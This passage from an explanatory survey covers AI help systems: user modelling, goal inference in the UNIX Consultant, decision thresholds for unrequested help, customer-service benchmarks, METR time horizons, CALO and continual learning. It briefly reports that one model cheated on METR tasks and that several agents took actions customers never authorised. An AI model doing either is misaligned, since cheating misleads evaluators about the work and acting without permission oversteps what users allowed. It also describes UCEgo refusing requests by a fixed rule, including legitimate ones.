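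Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, tested whether an assistant can learn when a particular person wants help. Their assistant, Coco, watches the desktop and adjusts its instructions based on whether people accept its offers of help. The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of offers that people wanted with the share of their needs that the assistant caught. In a simulation with four types of user, three models scored between 0.12 and 0.19 before adapting. They scored between 0.27 and 0.39 when given an exact description of the user type. Learning from the user's reactions helped more, and with the best form of adaptation they scored between 0.35 and 0.48. Adapting also led the models to make more unneeded offers, and the smallest model's rate rose from about 5% to 25%.

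Ten people then used Coco for a week, and the average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of them got no suggestion they found helpful. There was no comparison group, and the score counted a missed need only if the person asked Coco for help, so the true figures are probably lower. Coco's training also treats engagement with an offer as a sign that the offer was right, the same assumption that misled Microsoft's hidden experts. The score for the week is a better check because it counts an offer as correct only if the person gave it a thumbs-up.

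### When the user changes

A user model can also become outdated. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes Socratic discussion but, after becoming a chief executive, prefers direct advice without ever saying so. The benchmark has six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, and 4,245 questions that ask which of five replies fits the user's current preferences. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

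The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations. The overall scores therefore show little about how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use, but the pattern of errors shows a bias toward outdated replies. If errors had been spread evenly, 25% of them would have been outdated replies. All 25 models exceeded that share, but the average was only 29%. The models were also only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The bias is therefore modest, and most of the errors have some other cause.

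Clearer evidence comes from a test of two newer models on 200 of the questions. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra got 28.5% right and Gemini 4 got 63.5%. Keeping only the relevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the problem. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised the models' accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could use the new preference once the user stated it, but they often failed to infer it from the event. Storing notes or searching the history didn't solve this, because the user never mentions a preference for direct advice in the conversation about the new job.

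An assistant that revised its user model after every life event would also make mistakes. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the new experiences participants had planned were followed by large changes in several related preferences. When a user is promoted, the assistant has reason to suspect that their preferences have changed, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them.

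### Reasoning about other minds

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to track what other people believe, want and feel. If a colleague moves a file while its owner is at lunch, someone with a theory of mind will realise that the owner doesn't know, and will expect the owner to look in the old folder.

Language models can often work out what someone knows but fail to use it to predict what that person will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small models on short stories. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what a character knew in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted the character's behaviour in only 28.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. This suggests that the model tended to predict what the character would do if they knew everything the reader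 knew. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%, so part of the problem was that the model did not apply what it had already worked out.

*DialToM* (2026) found a similar gap with conversations. Most models could infer the speakers' mental states, but did badly at choosing how a conversation would continue when given only a description of those states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes predicting what others think or do from adapting one's own behaviour to the prediction. It gives the example of GPT-4, which could explain that two players with different preferences should take turns but did not take turns when it played. A help system has to adapt its behaviour too, because recognising that the user is a novice is useless if it still writes the answer for an expert.

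GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B are old models, and newer ones do better at acting on such predictions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play two games against computer opponents. In one, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, and the opponent is an employer who decides whether to inspect and adapts to what the player seems to expect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 human players. In the other, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, it did better than people.

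However, a player can do well in the employee game without predicting the employer accurately. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was told to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped more by changing the model's pattern of play than by giving it any insight into the employer.

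### A small case of social understanding?

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that speakers fit their words to what they think their listeners know, and treats this as part of theory of mind. By that description, UC does a small piece of social reasoning whenever it shortens an answer for an expert. A human consultant does the same task, but UC does it by looking up a grade in a table. This works because somebody has already decided which facts matter and how hard they are. The table contains nothing about how people come to know things or what they will do if they are mistaken.

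The same book discusses errors that models make in stories about false beliefs. In one well-known type of story, a bag has a misleading label but is transparent, so anyone looking at it can see what is inside. Many of the errors seem to come from a poor grasp of how such objects work rather than an inability to represent beliefs. Working out what another person knows therefore depends heavily on understanding the world they are in. For a spreadsheet user, that world is quite small. A help system mainly needs to know what the program shows on the screen to judge whether the user realises that their work is unsaved.

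Modelling one person's knowledge of one program is therefore a narrow form of social understanding, and success at it is poor evidence of the general ability. Designers can list most of what matters when someone uses a spreadsheet, as Lumière's designers did, and leave out the rest of the user's life. No one could write such a list for a person whose needs may change because of a wedding, a new job or a quarrel with a colleague. Systems based on language models can take such events into account without new programming. The general user model, for example, connected a friend's wedding invitation with the need to rent a suit. But HorizonBench suggests that such systems can't do this reliably when the user doesn't state the consequences.

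## Working out the user's goals and deciding when to act

A UC user might ask, "Does ls -r recursively list subdirectories?" The "ls" command lists a directory's contents, and a recursive listing also includes the contents of every directory nested inside it. The correct answer is "No", because "-r" only reverses the order of the list. But someone who asks this probably wants to know what "-r" does or how to get a recursive listing, and a bare "No" doesn't help with either. Wilensky and colleagues thought a better answer would explain what "-r" does and add that "ls -R", with a capital letter, gives a recursive listing.

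To answer this way, a system has to work out why the user asked. In UC, the goal analyser, PAGAN, does this. Its knowledge consists of "planfors", each of which links a goal to the steps people typically take to reach it. In one planfor, the goal is to know how to do a task, and the steps are to ask someone whether they know how and then to hear their explanation. PAGAN compares the user's sentence with the first step of each planfor. If one matches, PAGAN assumes that the user has that planfor's goal. It then checks whether that goal could be a step towards a larger one, so it can infer from a question about printing that the user wants to print a file.

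The Imagen question matches two planfors. In one, the user wants instructions, and in the other, the user wants to find out whether UC knows how to print. PAGAN rejects the second because the user model indicates that the user probably already knows that UC can do this. If the user model showed an expert who already knew the printing command, PAGAN would reject the first instead, since such a user is probably testing UC. PAGAN also keeps track of unfinished exchanges, so it can treat "Yes" as the answer to a question UC has just asked.

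The project's sample session includes a question much like the one about "ls -r". A user asks whether "rn" is used to rename files, and UC replies that "rn" is for reading news and "mv" renames files. This answer covers both of the underlying goals PAGAN had proposed. But PAGAN can only find goals that fit its stored planfors, so it would miss an unusual reason for asking.

### Finding a plan and its likely problems

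UC's planner, KIP, works out how to do what the user wants in UNIX. For most requests, it looks up a stored plan. When it has none, it looks for the most similar goal that has one. For example, UNIX had no command for moving a file to another machine, but "rcp" copied files between machines. KIP selects "rcp", detects that the original would still be on the first machine, and adds a step to delete it.

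KIP also checks whether a plan is likely to fail or do harm. It can't check every condition a plan depends on, such as whether there is electricity to print a file, so the builders stored "concerns", problems that experience had shown to be likely. If a user asks how to print Jim's file, UC gives the command and warns that it won't work without permission to read the file. If a user asks how to free up disk space, UC suggests deleting files but warns that they can't be recovered. KIP ignores minor concerns, turns moderate ones into warnings and rejects a plan that raises a serious one. Wilensky and colleagues admitted that UC's knowledge of concerns was fragmentary, so a similar question might get no warning.

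### A consultant with goals of its own

A human consultant sometimes refuses a request or offers information nobody asked for. *Intelligent Agents as a Basis for Natural Language Interfaces* (Chin, 1988) argues that a system can do this only if it is an agent with its own goals and plans. In UC, these come from UCEgo, which starts with a few permanent "themes", such as being a consultant and staying alive, and derives goals from them. The consultant theme leads to the goal of helping the user, and the staying-alive theme to the goal of preserving the computer system.

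These goals conflict when a user asks, "How can I crash the system?" PAGAN infers that the user wants to know how to crash the system and presumably wants to crash it. UCEgo adopts the goal of preventing the crash. The user model indicates that the user doesn't know how to cause one, so UCEgo can prevent it by keeping the user from finding out. But its usual goal of helping the user calls for an answer. UCEgo resolves the conflict by looking up which goal has priority. If the goals themselves aren't ranked, it compares the themes they came from. Staying alive outranks being a consultant, so UC replies, "I'm sorry, I cannot tell you."

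This refusal comes from a fixed ranking and a rule that detects attempts to crash the system, though it looks like moral judgement. UCEgo had about 70 rules, and only a few concerned threats to the system. An administrator with a good reason to crash a test machine would get the same refusal. Someone who asked for a command that happened to fill up the disk might well get an answer, because UC would refuse only if it detected the danger.

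### A threshold for unrequested help

UCEgo's ranking doesn't use probabilities, but it is usually uncertain whether a user wants help they didn't ask for. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a rule for handling this uncertainty and applied it in Lookout, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, Lookout estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

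The rule requires a value, or utility, between 0 and 1 for each of four outcomes, which depend on whether the user wants help and whether the system gives it. The values below are invented.

| | System helps | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| User wants help | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| User doesn't want help | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

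$$\text{help} = 1.0\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{do nothing} = 0.4\,p + 1.0\,(1-p)$$

The system should help when the first amount is larger. The two are equal when

$$(1.0-0.4)\,p = (1.0-0.2)\,(1-p)$$

The left side is the benefit of wanted help multiplied by the chance that the user wants it. The right side is the harm of unwanted help multiplied by the chance that the user doesn't. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

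$$p^{*} = \frac{\text{harm}}{\text{harm}+\text{benefit}} = \frac{0.8}{0.8+0.6} \approx 0.57$$

The system should therefore help if the probability is above 0.57. In the earlier Lumière example it was 0.625, so the system should help. The threshold rises if the user is concentrating hard on something else, because an interruption then does more harm. It falls if the user is in a hurry and would suffer more without help. For instance, if going without help is worth only 0.1, the threshold is 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47.

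Horvitz added a third option, asking the user. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants help and 0.7 if not. The system should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants help is below about 0.43, ask if it is between 0.43 and 0.71, and act if it is above 0.71. With this option, the system in the Lumière example should ask rather than act.

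Lookout also reduced the harm of wrong guesses. If it couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. It waited longer before offering help with a long message, because people needed time to read it. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. Horvitz gives no figures for how often Lookout's judgements were correct. The rule is sound, but the quality of its decisions depends on the probabilities and utilities that go into it. Users could change the utilities or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting.

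### Which of these abilities does general intelligence require?

"Pursuing goals" can mean inferring what someone else wants, keeping to a goal over many steps, or choosing goals of one's own. UC had some ability to infer goals, through PAGAN. It could plan several steps but couldn't carry them out, so it never had to keep to a goal when something unexpected happened. UCEgo adopted goals that the user hadn't given it, but people had written and ranked the themes that those goals came from.

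All three definitions of general intelligence discussed earlier require a system to keep to a goal. In some of Legg and Hutter's environments, the reward comes only after a long series of actions. Some of the tasks a system might have to learn under Chollet's definition take many steps, and so do many of the intellectual tasks people can do.

Whether general AI must be able to infer other people's goals depends on how general intelligence is defined. If it means having the range of human abilities, inferring goals is clearly necessary, since teaching, negotiating and giving advice all depend on it. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the ability raises a system's score only in environments where other agents matter, which are presumably complex and therefore receive little weight.

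None of the definitions requires a system to choose its own ultimate goals. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reward comes from the environment, and in Chollet's tests, someone else sets the task. The system only has to choose intermediate goals, as KIP does when it adds a step to delete the original file. The human standard is more demanding, because deciding which research question is worth years of work is an intellectual task. But a system could make that decision when asked, without tending to start the research by itself.

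This supports the view that autonomy and generality are separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who proposed the five levels of generality, grade autonomy on a separate scale. Lookout could act without being asked but only handled scheduling, whereas a chatbot that waits for every request may be able to discuss almost any subject. The two are harder to separate when a system can't finish a task without a person's help, because part of the ability then belongs to the person. This doesn't apply to a system that could continue but has to wait for permission.

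### Tests with simulated customers

Customer-service tests give some of the clearest evidence on how well current agents infer goals and keep to them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which one language model plays a customer and the agent has to help, following a written policy and using tools to read and change a database. *CAST* (2026) describes the shop version, which has 115 tasks, such as returns and address changes, 1,000 orders and 15 tools. At the end of the conversation, the test compares the database with the state it should be in, so an agent gets no credit for merely sounding helpful.

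Companies need agents that succeed every time, so the test also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a success rate of 75%, but its pass^4 is only 15/70, or about 21%. In 2024, the best agents succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 in the shop was below 25%.

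The follow-up test, *τ²-Bench* (2025), added technical support for telephone customers. Only the customer can take some of the necessary steps, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, so the agent has to give instructions in the right order and find out what happened. UC was in this position with every request. Other tasks require the agent to refuse a request that the policy forbids, much as UC refused to explain how to crash the system.

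Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that the best models now often exceed 80% on the shop, airline and telephone tasks. Sierra created these tests and also sells customer-service agents. It therefore added a harder test about a bank, in which agents must search 698 documents for the relevant products and procedures. An average task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Sierra's comparison doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current score is probably higher.

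GPT-5.5's pass^4 was 20.6%. If it had the same 37.4% chance on every task, it would succeed four times in a row only about 2% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because it does some tasks reliably and fails others nearly every time. This is more useful to a bank than random failure would be, if the bank can tell the two kinds of task apart.

Many of the failures involved losing track of the customer's goal. Weak agents searched the documents once at the start and stuck to their original plan even when the customer mentioned something new, such as a medical emergency. Better agents searched again. Many models also did what the customer wanted but then took another action without permission, such as reporting fraud when the customer only needed a new card.

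Spoken conversation makes it harder to keep to a goal. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that voice agents sometimes completed one part of a request and forgot the rest, and that many other failures began when the agent misheard a name or email address. But Sierra also found that the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents.

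These tests have several weaknesses. Sierra had to correct many of the older tasks after outside audits found wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that a small ambiguity in a policy can decide whether an agent passes. The customers are language models that follow a script, whereas real customers may lie, give up or not know what they want. A high score shows that an agent can find and keep to a goal somebody has already defined clearly, which is easier than much of what Lumière's hidden experts had to do.

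### How long a task can an agent finish?

Most support conversations are fairly short, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures whether agents can finish much longer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do the tasks to establish how long each one typically takes. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half.

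A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

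METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. The time horizon is therefore good evidence about how well a system keeps to a goal, though longer tasks can also be harder in other ways.

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements to include the newest public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would grow about tenfold in a year.

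The update also included tasks that require more judgement, and models did worse on these. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result bears on the ability to choose goals, because designing a worthwhile test involves deciding what is worth finding out. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason for the gap is that developers can easily train models on tasks whose answers software can check, but training is much harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

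The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could become about 17 or 92 hours.

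Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

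A bigger problem is that METR couldn't give a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Counting cheating as failure seems right for judging an assistant, because the user wants the work done, and an agent that cheats is pursuing a passing score instead, however persistently.

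Ordinary work also comes with fewer clear instructions than METR's original tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. This is compatible with a time horizon of a week, since METR's human testers, like new employees, know little about the project when they begin, whereas long-serving employees know what their colleagues want without being told.

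### New tools and new rules

To use UC for the pharmacy label printer, programmers could keep some of PAGAN's planfors, because people everywhere ask how-to questions in much the same way. They would have to write new KIP plans for each of the printer's commands, and new concerns, such as an empty roll of labels. UCEgo would need rules about threats to patients as well as to the computer.

A current agent can work out the steps for a command without a person writing a plan, provided it has access to the tools, descriptions of what they do, and a written policy. The bank test checks this ability directly, because some of its tools appear only in the documents. Even when Sierra gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only about 40%, at a time when the best models were exceeding 80% in the older settings. This gap doesn't measure domain transfer alone, because the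 bank's tasks are harder and developers have had longer to train models for the older tests.

Success at long tasks in one field is also a poor guide to success in others. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so anyone who moves an agent to a new field has to test it there.

People must also decide how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the pharmacy's agent can print a replacement label without being asked. If it wrongly does nothing, the pharmacist can print the label in a few seconds, so that outcome is worth 0.9. An unwanted label might end up on the wrong bottle, so that outcome is worth 0. With the other two values still at 1.0, Horvitz's threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, instead of 0.57. The formula stays the same in the new setting, but, as with clarifying questions, someone who knows the pharmacy has to supply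 the values.

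## Learning from experience and keeping what was learned

A help system can learn a fact, such as a printer's new name, adapt to a person, such as a colleague who likes short answers, or acquire a skill, such as tracing printer faults it has never seen before. It can do any of these without the others, so the claim that it "learns" means little until we know what it can do afterwards that it couldn't do before.

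### Teaching UC a command

The builders of a system like UC usually extended it by interviewing an expert and programming in the answers. This work stopped once the builders moved on, and Wilensky and colleagues considered it tedious and error-prone. Their alternative, UCTeacher, let a UNIX expert add facts by typing ordinary English.

In a demonstration, UC started without the print command, so it could only ask a user who wanted to print a file to rephrase the question. An expert then told UCTeacher that there was a new command. UCTeacher asked for its name (lpr), its use (printing files) and where the output went (the line printer). It then stated that typing "lpr filename" would print that file on the line printer, and the expert confirmed this. From then on, UC answered the question correctly.

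UCTeacher chose its questions using its builders' lists of the minimum information that each kind of concept needed. For running a UNIX command, the list included the command's name, its purpose and the format in which to type it. UCTeacher also had notes on how to obtain each item. For example, it had to ask for a command's name because nothing else about the command reveals it. The expert's answer prompted the question about the output, since the concept of printing a file was incomplete without a destination.

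UCTeacher assumed a format for "lpr" instead of asking for one. It classified "lpr" as a command that works on files, and such commands had a default format. It did this by concretion, the step from a general concept to a more specific one that UC also used to understand questions. The default could be wrong, so the restatement at the end gave the expert a chance to correct it. When an expert typed "Use the rm command to delete files", UCTeacher had all the information it needed and only asked for confirmation.

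Finally, UCTeacher saved the new facts in UC's knowledge file, so they lasted. But UC already had concepts for files, printing and destinations, and UCTeacher only added one more command. Before a pharmacist could teach UC anything about a label printer, programmers would have to define the concept of a drug label and list the facts UC needed about one.

### From killing a conversation to killing a process

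UCTeacher could go a little beyond what people told it when an expert used a metaphor. Martin (1986), in *Views From a Kill*, gives the example "You can kill a process by typing ^C", where a process is a running program. UCTeacher's literal definition of "kill" required a living victim, so it didn't fit a process.

UCTeacher first searched its hierarchy of metaphors for the most specific one that could cover the new sentence. It found personification, which treats something abstract as a person. Next, it looked through the personifying uses of "kill" that it already had and chose the one whose victim was most like a process. This was "kill a conversation", because a conversation and a running program are both continuing activities that can end. UCTeacher then copied the meaning across, so that killing a process meant ending it, and stored the new use for next time.

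The comparison used only the fact that conversations can end, and ignored the rest of UCTeacher's information about them, such as the fact that they involve people talking. The stored meaning also linked the effect of killing to the effect of ending a process. This kind of link makes it possible to interpret "the process died", one of the phrases that Wilensky and colleagues say UCTeacher could work out from "kill a process". It could also work out "close a file" from "open a file".

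UCTeacher did more than store facts, because it could interpret phrases that nobody had explained to it. But it could do this only if a person had already entered a similar metaphor, and it improved only UC's vocabulary, so UC would be no better at tasks such as working out why a process had died.

UC also stored facts about its users, and at one point this caused it to give no answer when a user repeated a question. After the first answer, the user model recorded that the user knew the information, so UC left out the whole answer the second time. Remembering an earlier conversation is useful only if the system also allows for the user having forgotten it.

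### CALO, an assistant that had to learn on the job

In 2003, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started a far larger attempt to build an assistant that learns. CALO, short for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes", was meant to help military commanders and office workers handle routine chores and information overload. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, led the work. According to a 2013 HuffPost history of Siri, the project involved 500 people in 27 teams and received $150 million over five years.

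Machine-learning programs had typically been trained on a fixed set of data and then tested. CALO's components had to learn while they worked, from whatever came up. They also had to do so without anyone adding code, according to *An introduction to CALO* (van Bergen, 2017).

CALO had three main parts. An information assistant collected a user's email, files, contacts and calendar entries and worked out which people and projects they belonged to. A meeting assistant transcribed discussions and picked out decisions and tasks, and a project assistant managed the user's time and carried out chores. What one part learned could help another. For example, MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) reports that speech recognition was more accurate when CALO already had information about who was in the room and what slang and documents they used.

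The scheduling component, PTIME, adapted to individual users. When someone asked for a meeting "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", it typically displayed ten possible schedules. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, explains that PTIME rated some of these highly and chose others for variety. The user picked one, and PTIME updated its model of the user's preferences by comparing that choice with the rejected options. The variety helped it learn, since a choice among ten similar schedules would have revealed little about the user's preferences. But users had little patience for bad suggestions, which were most likely when they first started using PTIME, so the team let them state some preferences at the start.

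Other components learned procedures, which are closer to skills. A user could tell one called Tailor, "Prepay with my credit card when the fee is less than $500." Tailor found the step this applied to, worked out which fee the user meant, simulated how the change would affect the rest of the plan and asked for confirmation. Another component learned from demonstrations, so users could teach CALO to buy books online or search for bed-and-breakfasts that met certain criteria. A learned procedure for buying books works for titles the user never mentioned, but it can't be used to book a room.

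### How DARPA tested the learning

Every year, an independent evaluator compared two versions of the same CALO software, one with everything it had learned during a week of use and one without that learning. This is a good design because any difference between the two should come from what CALO learned and not from what its programmers built.

Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, describe how this worked for PTIME. The evaluator wrote about 60 question templates and showed them to the developers, who improved PTIME with these in mind. In the project's second year, the evaluator chose nine of the templates and made three questions from each. One template asked CALO to rank several possible times for a meeting, given everyone's schedules and locations. A human arbitrator with access to all the calendars decided the correct order. The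 score came from Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = 2(\tau + 1)$$

Five meeting times make ten pairs. If CALO puts eight of them in the right order, tau is 0.6 and the score is 3.2 out of 4. A random ranking gets about five pairs right, which gives a tau of about 0 and a score of about 2, so half marks on this question were no better than chance.

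Some multiple-choice questions had a worse problem, because the version without learning could beat the target for the version *with* learning by luck. Suppose each question has two possible answers, equally likely to be right, and the version without learning always picks the first. It has a three in eight chance of getting exactly two of the three questions right, which would score 2.67 out of 4 and beat the target. Including the chance of getting all three right, it would beat the target half the time.

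Other faults could hide real learning. If another component used so much memory that PTIME slowed down, people used PTIME less, so it had less to learn from. The evaluator and DARPA's monitors were satisfied that the results were valid, but with so few questions, luck could affect the results enough that modest differences between the two versions are weak evidence of learning.

The test measured whether CALO had learned, not whether it was worth using. People used it in a dedicated room, with guidance on what to try, rather than at their own desks. Yorke-Smith reports that the PTIME team later thought the evaluation should have put more emphasis on usefulness and usability. HuffPost describes the finished assistant as still too rough for office computers.

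RADAR, a sister project at Carnegie Mellon University, gives better evidence that learning helped people with their work. In *RADAR*, Freed et al. (2008) compared how well people with too much email did using RADAR with learning, RADAR without learning, only ordinary commercial software, or a human assistant. People using the learning version did clearly best. In *The design and evaluation of user interfaces*, Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2008) report that novices' overall scores were 37% better with RADAR. That figure reflects the whole system, including its interface, so learning accounts for only part of it.

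### What Siri took from CALO

Adam Cheyer, the SRI engineer who worked on assembling CALO, left in 2007 to help found Siri. SRI let the company license key software from CALO in exchange for a stake in it. Siri's founders also drew on Vanguard, a separate SRI program that had produced a more limited but more practical assistant for phones. Siri appeared as an iPhone app in early 2010. Apple soon bought the company and released its own version in October 2011.

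Siri, the best-known descendant of a project about learning, owed its early success mainly to language understanding and connections to other services, and little to learning from experience. The app could draw on 42 web services, though Apple later removed most of those connections. It represented a restaurant, for instance, as having an address, a type of cuisine and a price range. HuffPost reports that it was only "on the verge" of picking up users' preferences when it first came out.

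### Three places to keep something

A present-day assistant can keep information in the text of the current conversation, in saved notes or in the language model itself.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. If a pharmacist writes that the label printer is now called "rx2", the model can use the name straight away, because that sentence is part of the input for each reply. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, so the information lasts only as long as the scaffold keeps including it in the input. In a long conversation, the scaffold may cut the sentence or replace it with a summary that omits the name. Even if the sentence is still there, the model may overlook it among thousands of other lines.

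To keep the name for longer, the scaffold can save a note in a file or database. On later requests, it searches for relevant notes and adds them to the context window. The weights still don't change, but the note lasts until someone deletes it. This method can fail at each step. The assistant may not save the note, or may save something false, as the general user model did when it took a person's interests from a phishing email. A search for "labels won't come out" may miss a note about "rx2". The note may also be out of date by the time the assistant finds it.

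Further training on new examples changes the weights, so what the model learns affects every conversation with that version without the scaffold having to retrieve it. This is the only one of the three methods that changes the model's abilities. It is slower and more expensive than saving a note, and a false fact in the weights is much harder to find and remove than a false line in a file. Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the examples.

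### Why new training can erase old abilities

The same weights in a model contribute to many answers, so changing them to correct one answer can spoil others. Researchers call severe cases "catastrophic forgetting".

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows this. For an old question, the model's answer is *a* + *b*, and the correct answer is 2. The model has learned *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. For a new question, its answer is *a* alone, and the correct answer is 3. Training on the new question raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* unchanged, because *b* has no effect on that answer. The model now gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

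The model could give both answers, 3 and 2, with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. Training on both questions together finds this solution, but training on the new question alone can't, because nothing in the new example indicates that *b* should change. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this takes more computing, and they need the old examples or a good substitute.

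Another approach is to change only the weights that matter for the new material. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for each input. They taught it new facts by updating only the slots that were active much more often for those facts than for ordinary text. Teaching it the same facts by updating all the weights reduced its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 71%. Updating only the selected slots reduced it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

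Forgetting also depends on how the model learns. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared training on examples of correct answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. When both methods reached a similar level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities. They attribute this to the fact that many sets of weights can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one that changes the model's behaviour less. Reinforcement learning suits skills better than facts, because a model that has never seen the name "rx2" is unlikely to produce it by chance and earn a reward.

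Both results show that learning doesn't have to cause forgetting, but they come from controlled experiments with chosen material. An assistant that trained on its daily work for a year would be learning from much less orderly material, including its own mistakes.

### How well do assistants remember?

Saved text avoids this kind of forgetting, but assistants still have trouble using it. *LongMemEval*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), contains 500 questions about long conversation histories between a user and an assistant. Some require combining remarks from several conversations, some depend on dates, and some are about facts that have since changed. Others have no answer in the history, so the assistant should say it doesn't know. Commercial assistants and models with long context windows were about 30% less accurate when they had to remember information across many conversations.

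Those systems are now old, and newer models handle long texts better. But even the newer models tested on HorizonBench often failed to infer what a remembered event meant for the user's preferences.

Notes can also get worse as an assistant revises them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept one document of advice to itself and rewrote all of it after each task. After 60 steps, the document was 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the agent shortened it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no such document. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by storing the advice as separate items and adding or editing a few at a time.

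As of late 2026, assistants can easily store facts, and they can adapt to a person to some extent, as the desktop assistant Coco's improvement over a week suggests. Researchers have also found ways to add knowledge to a model's weights with much less damage than before. But none of these experiments shows an assistant that keeps learning new skills through months of ordinary use while retaining its old ones.

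### Better at helping, or only better informed?

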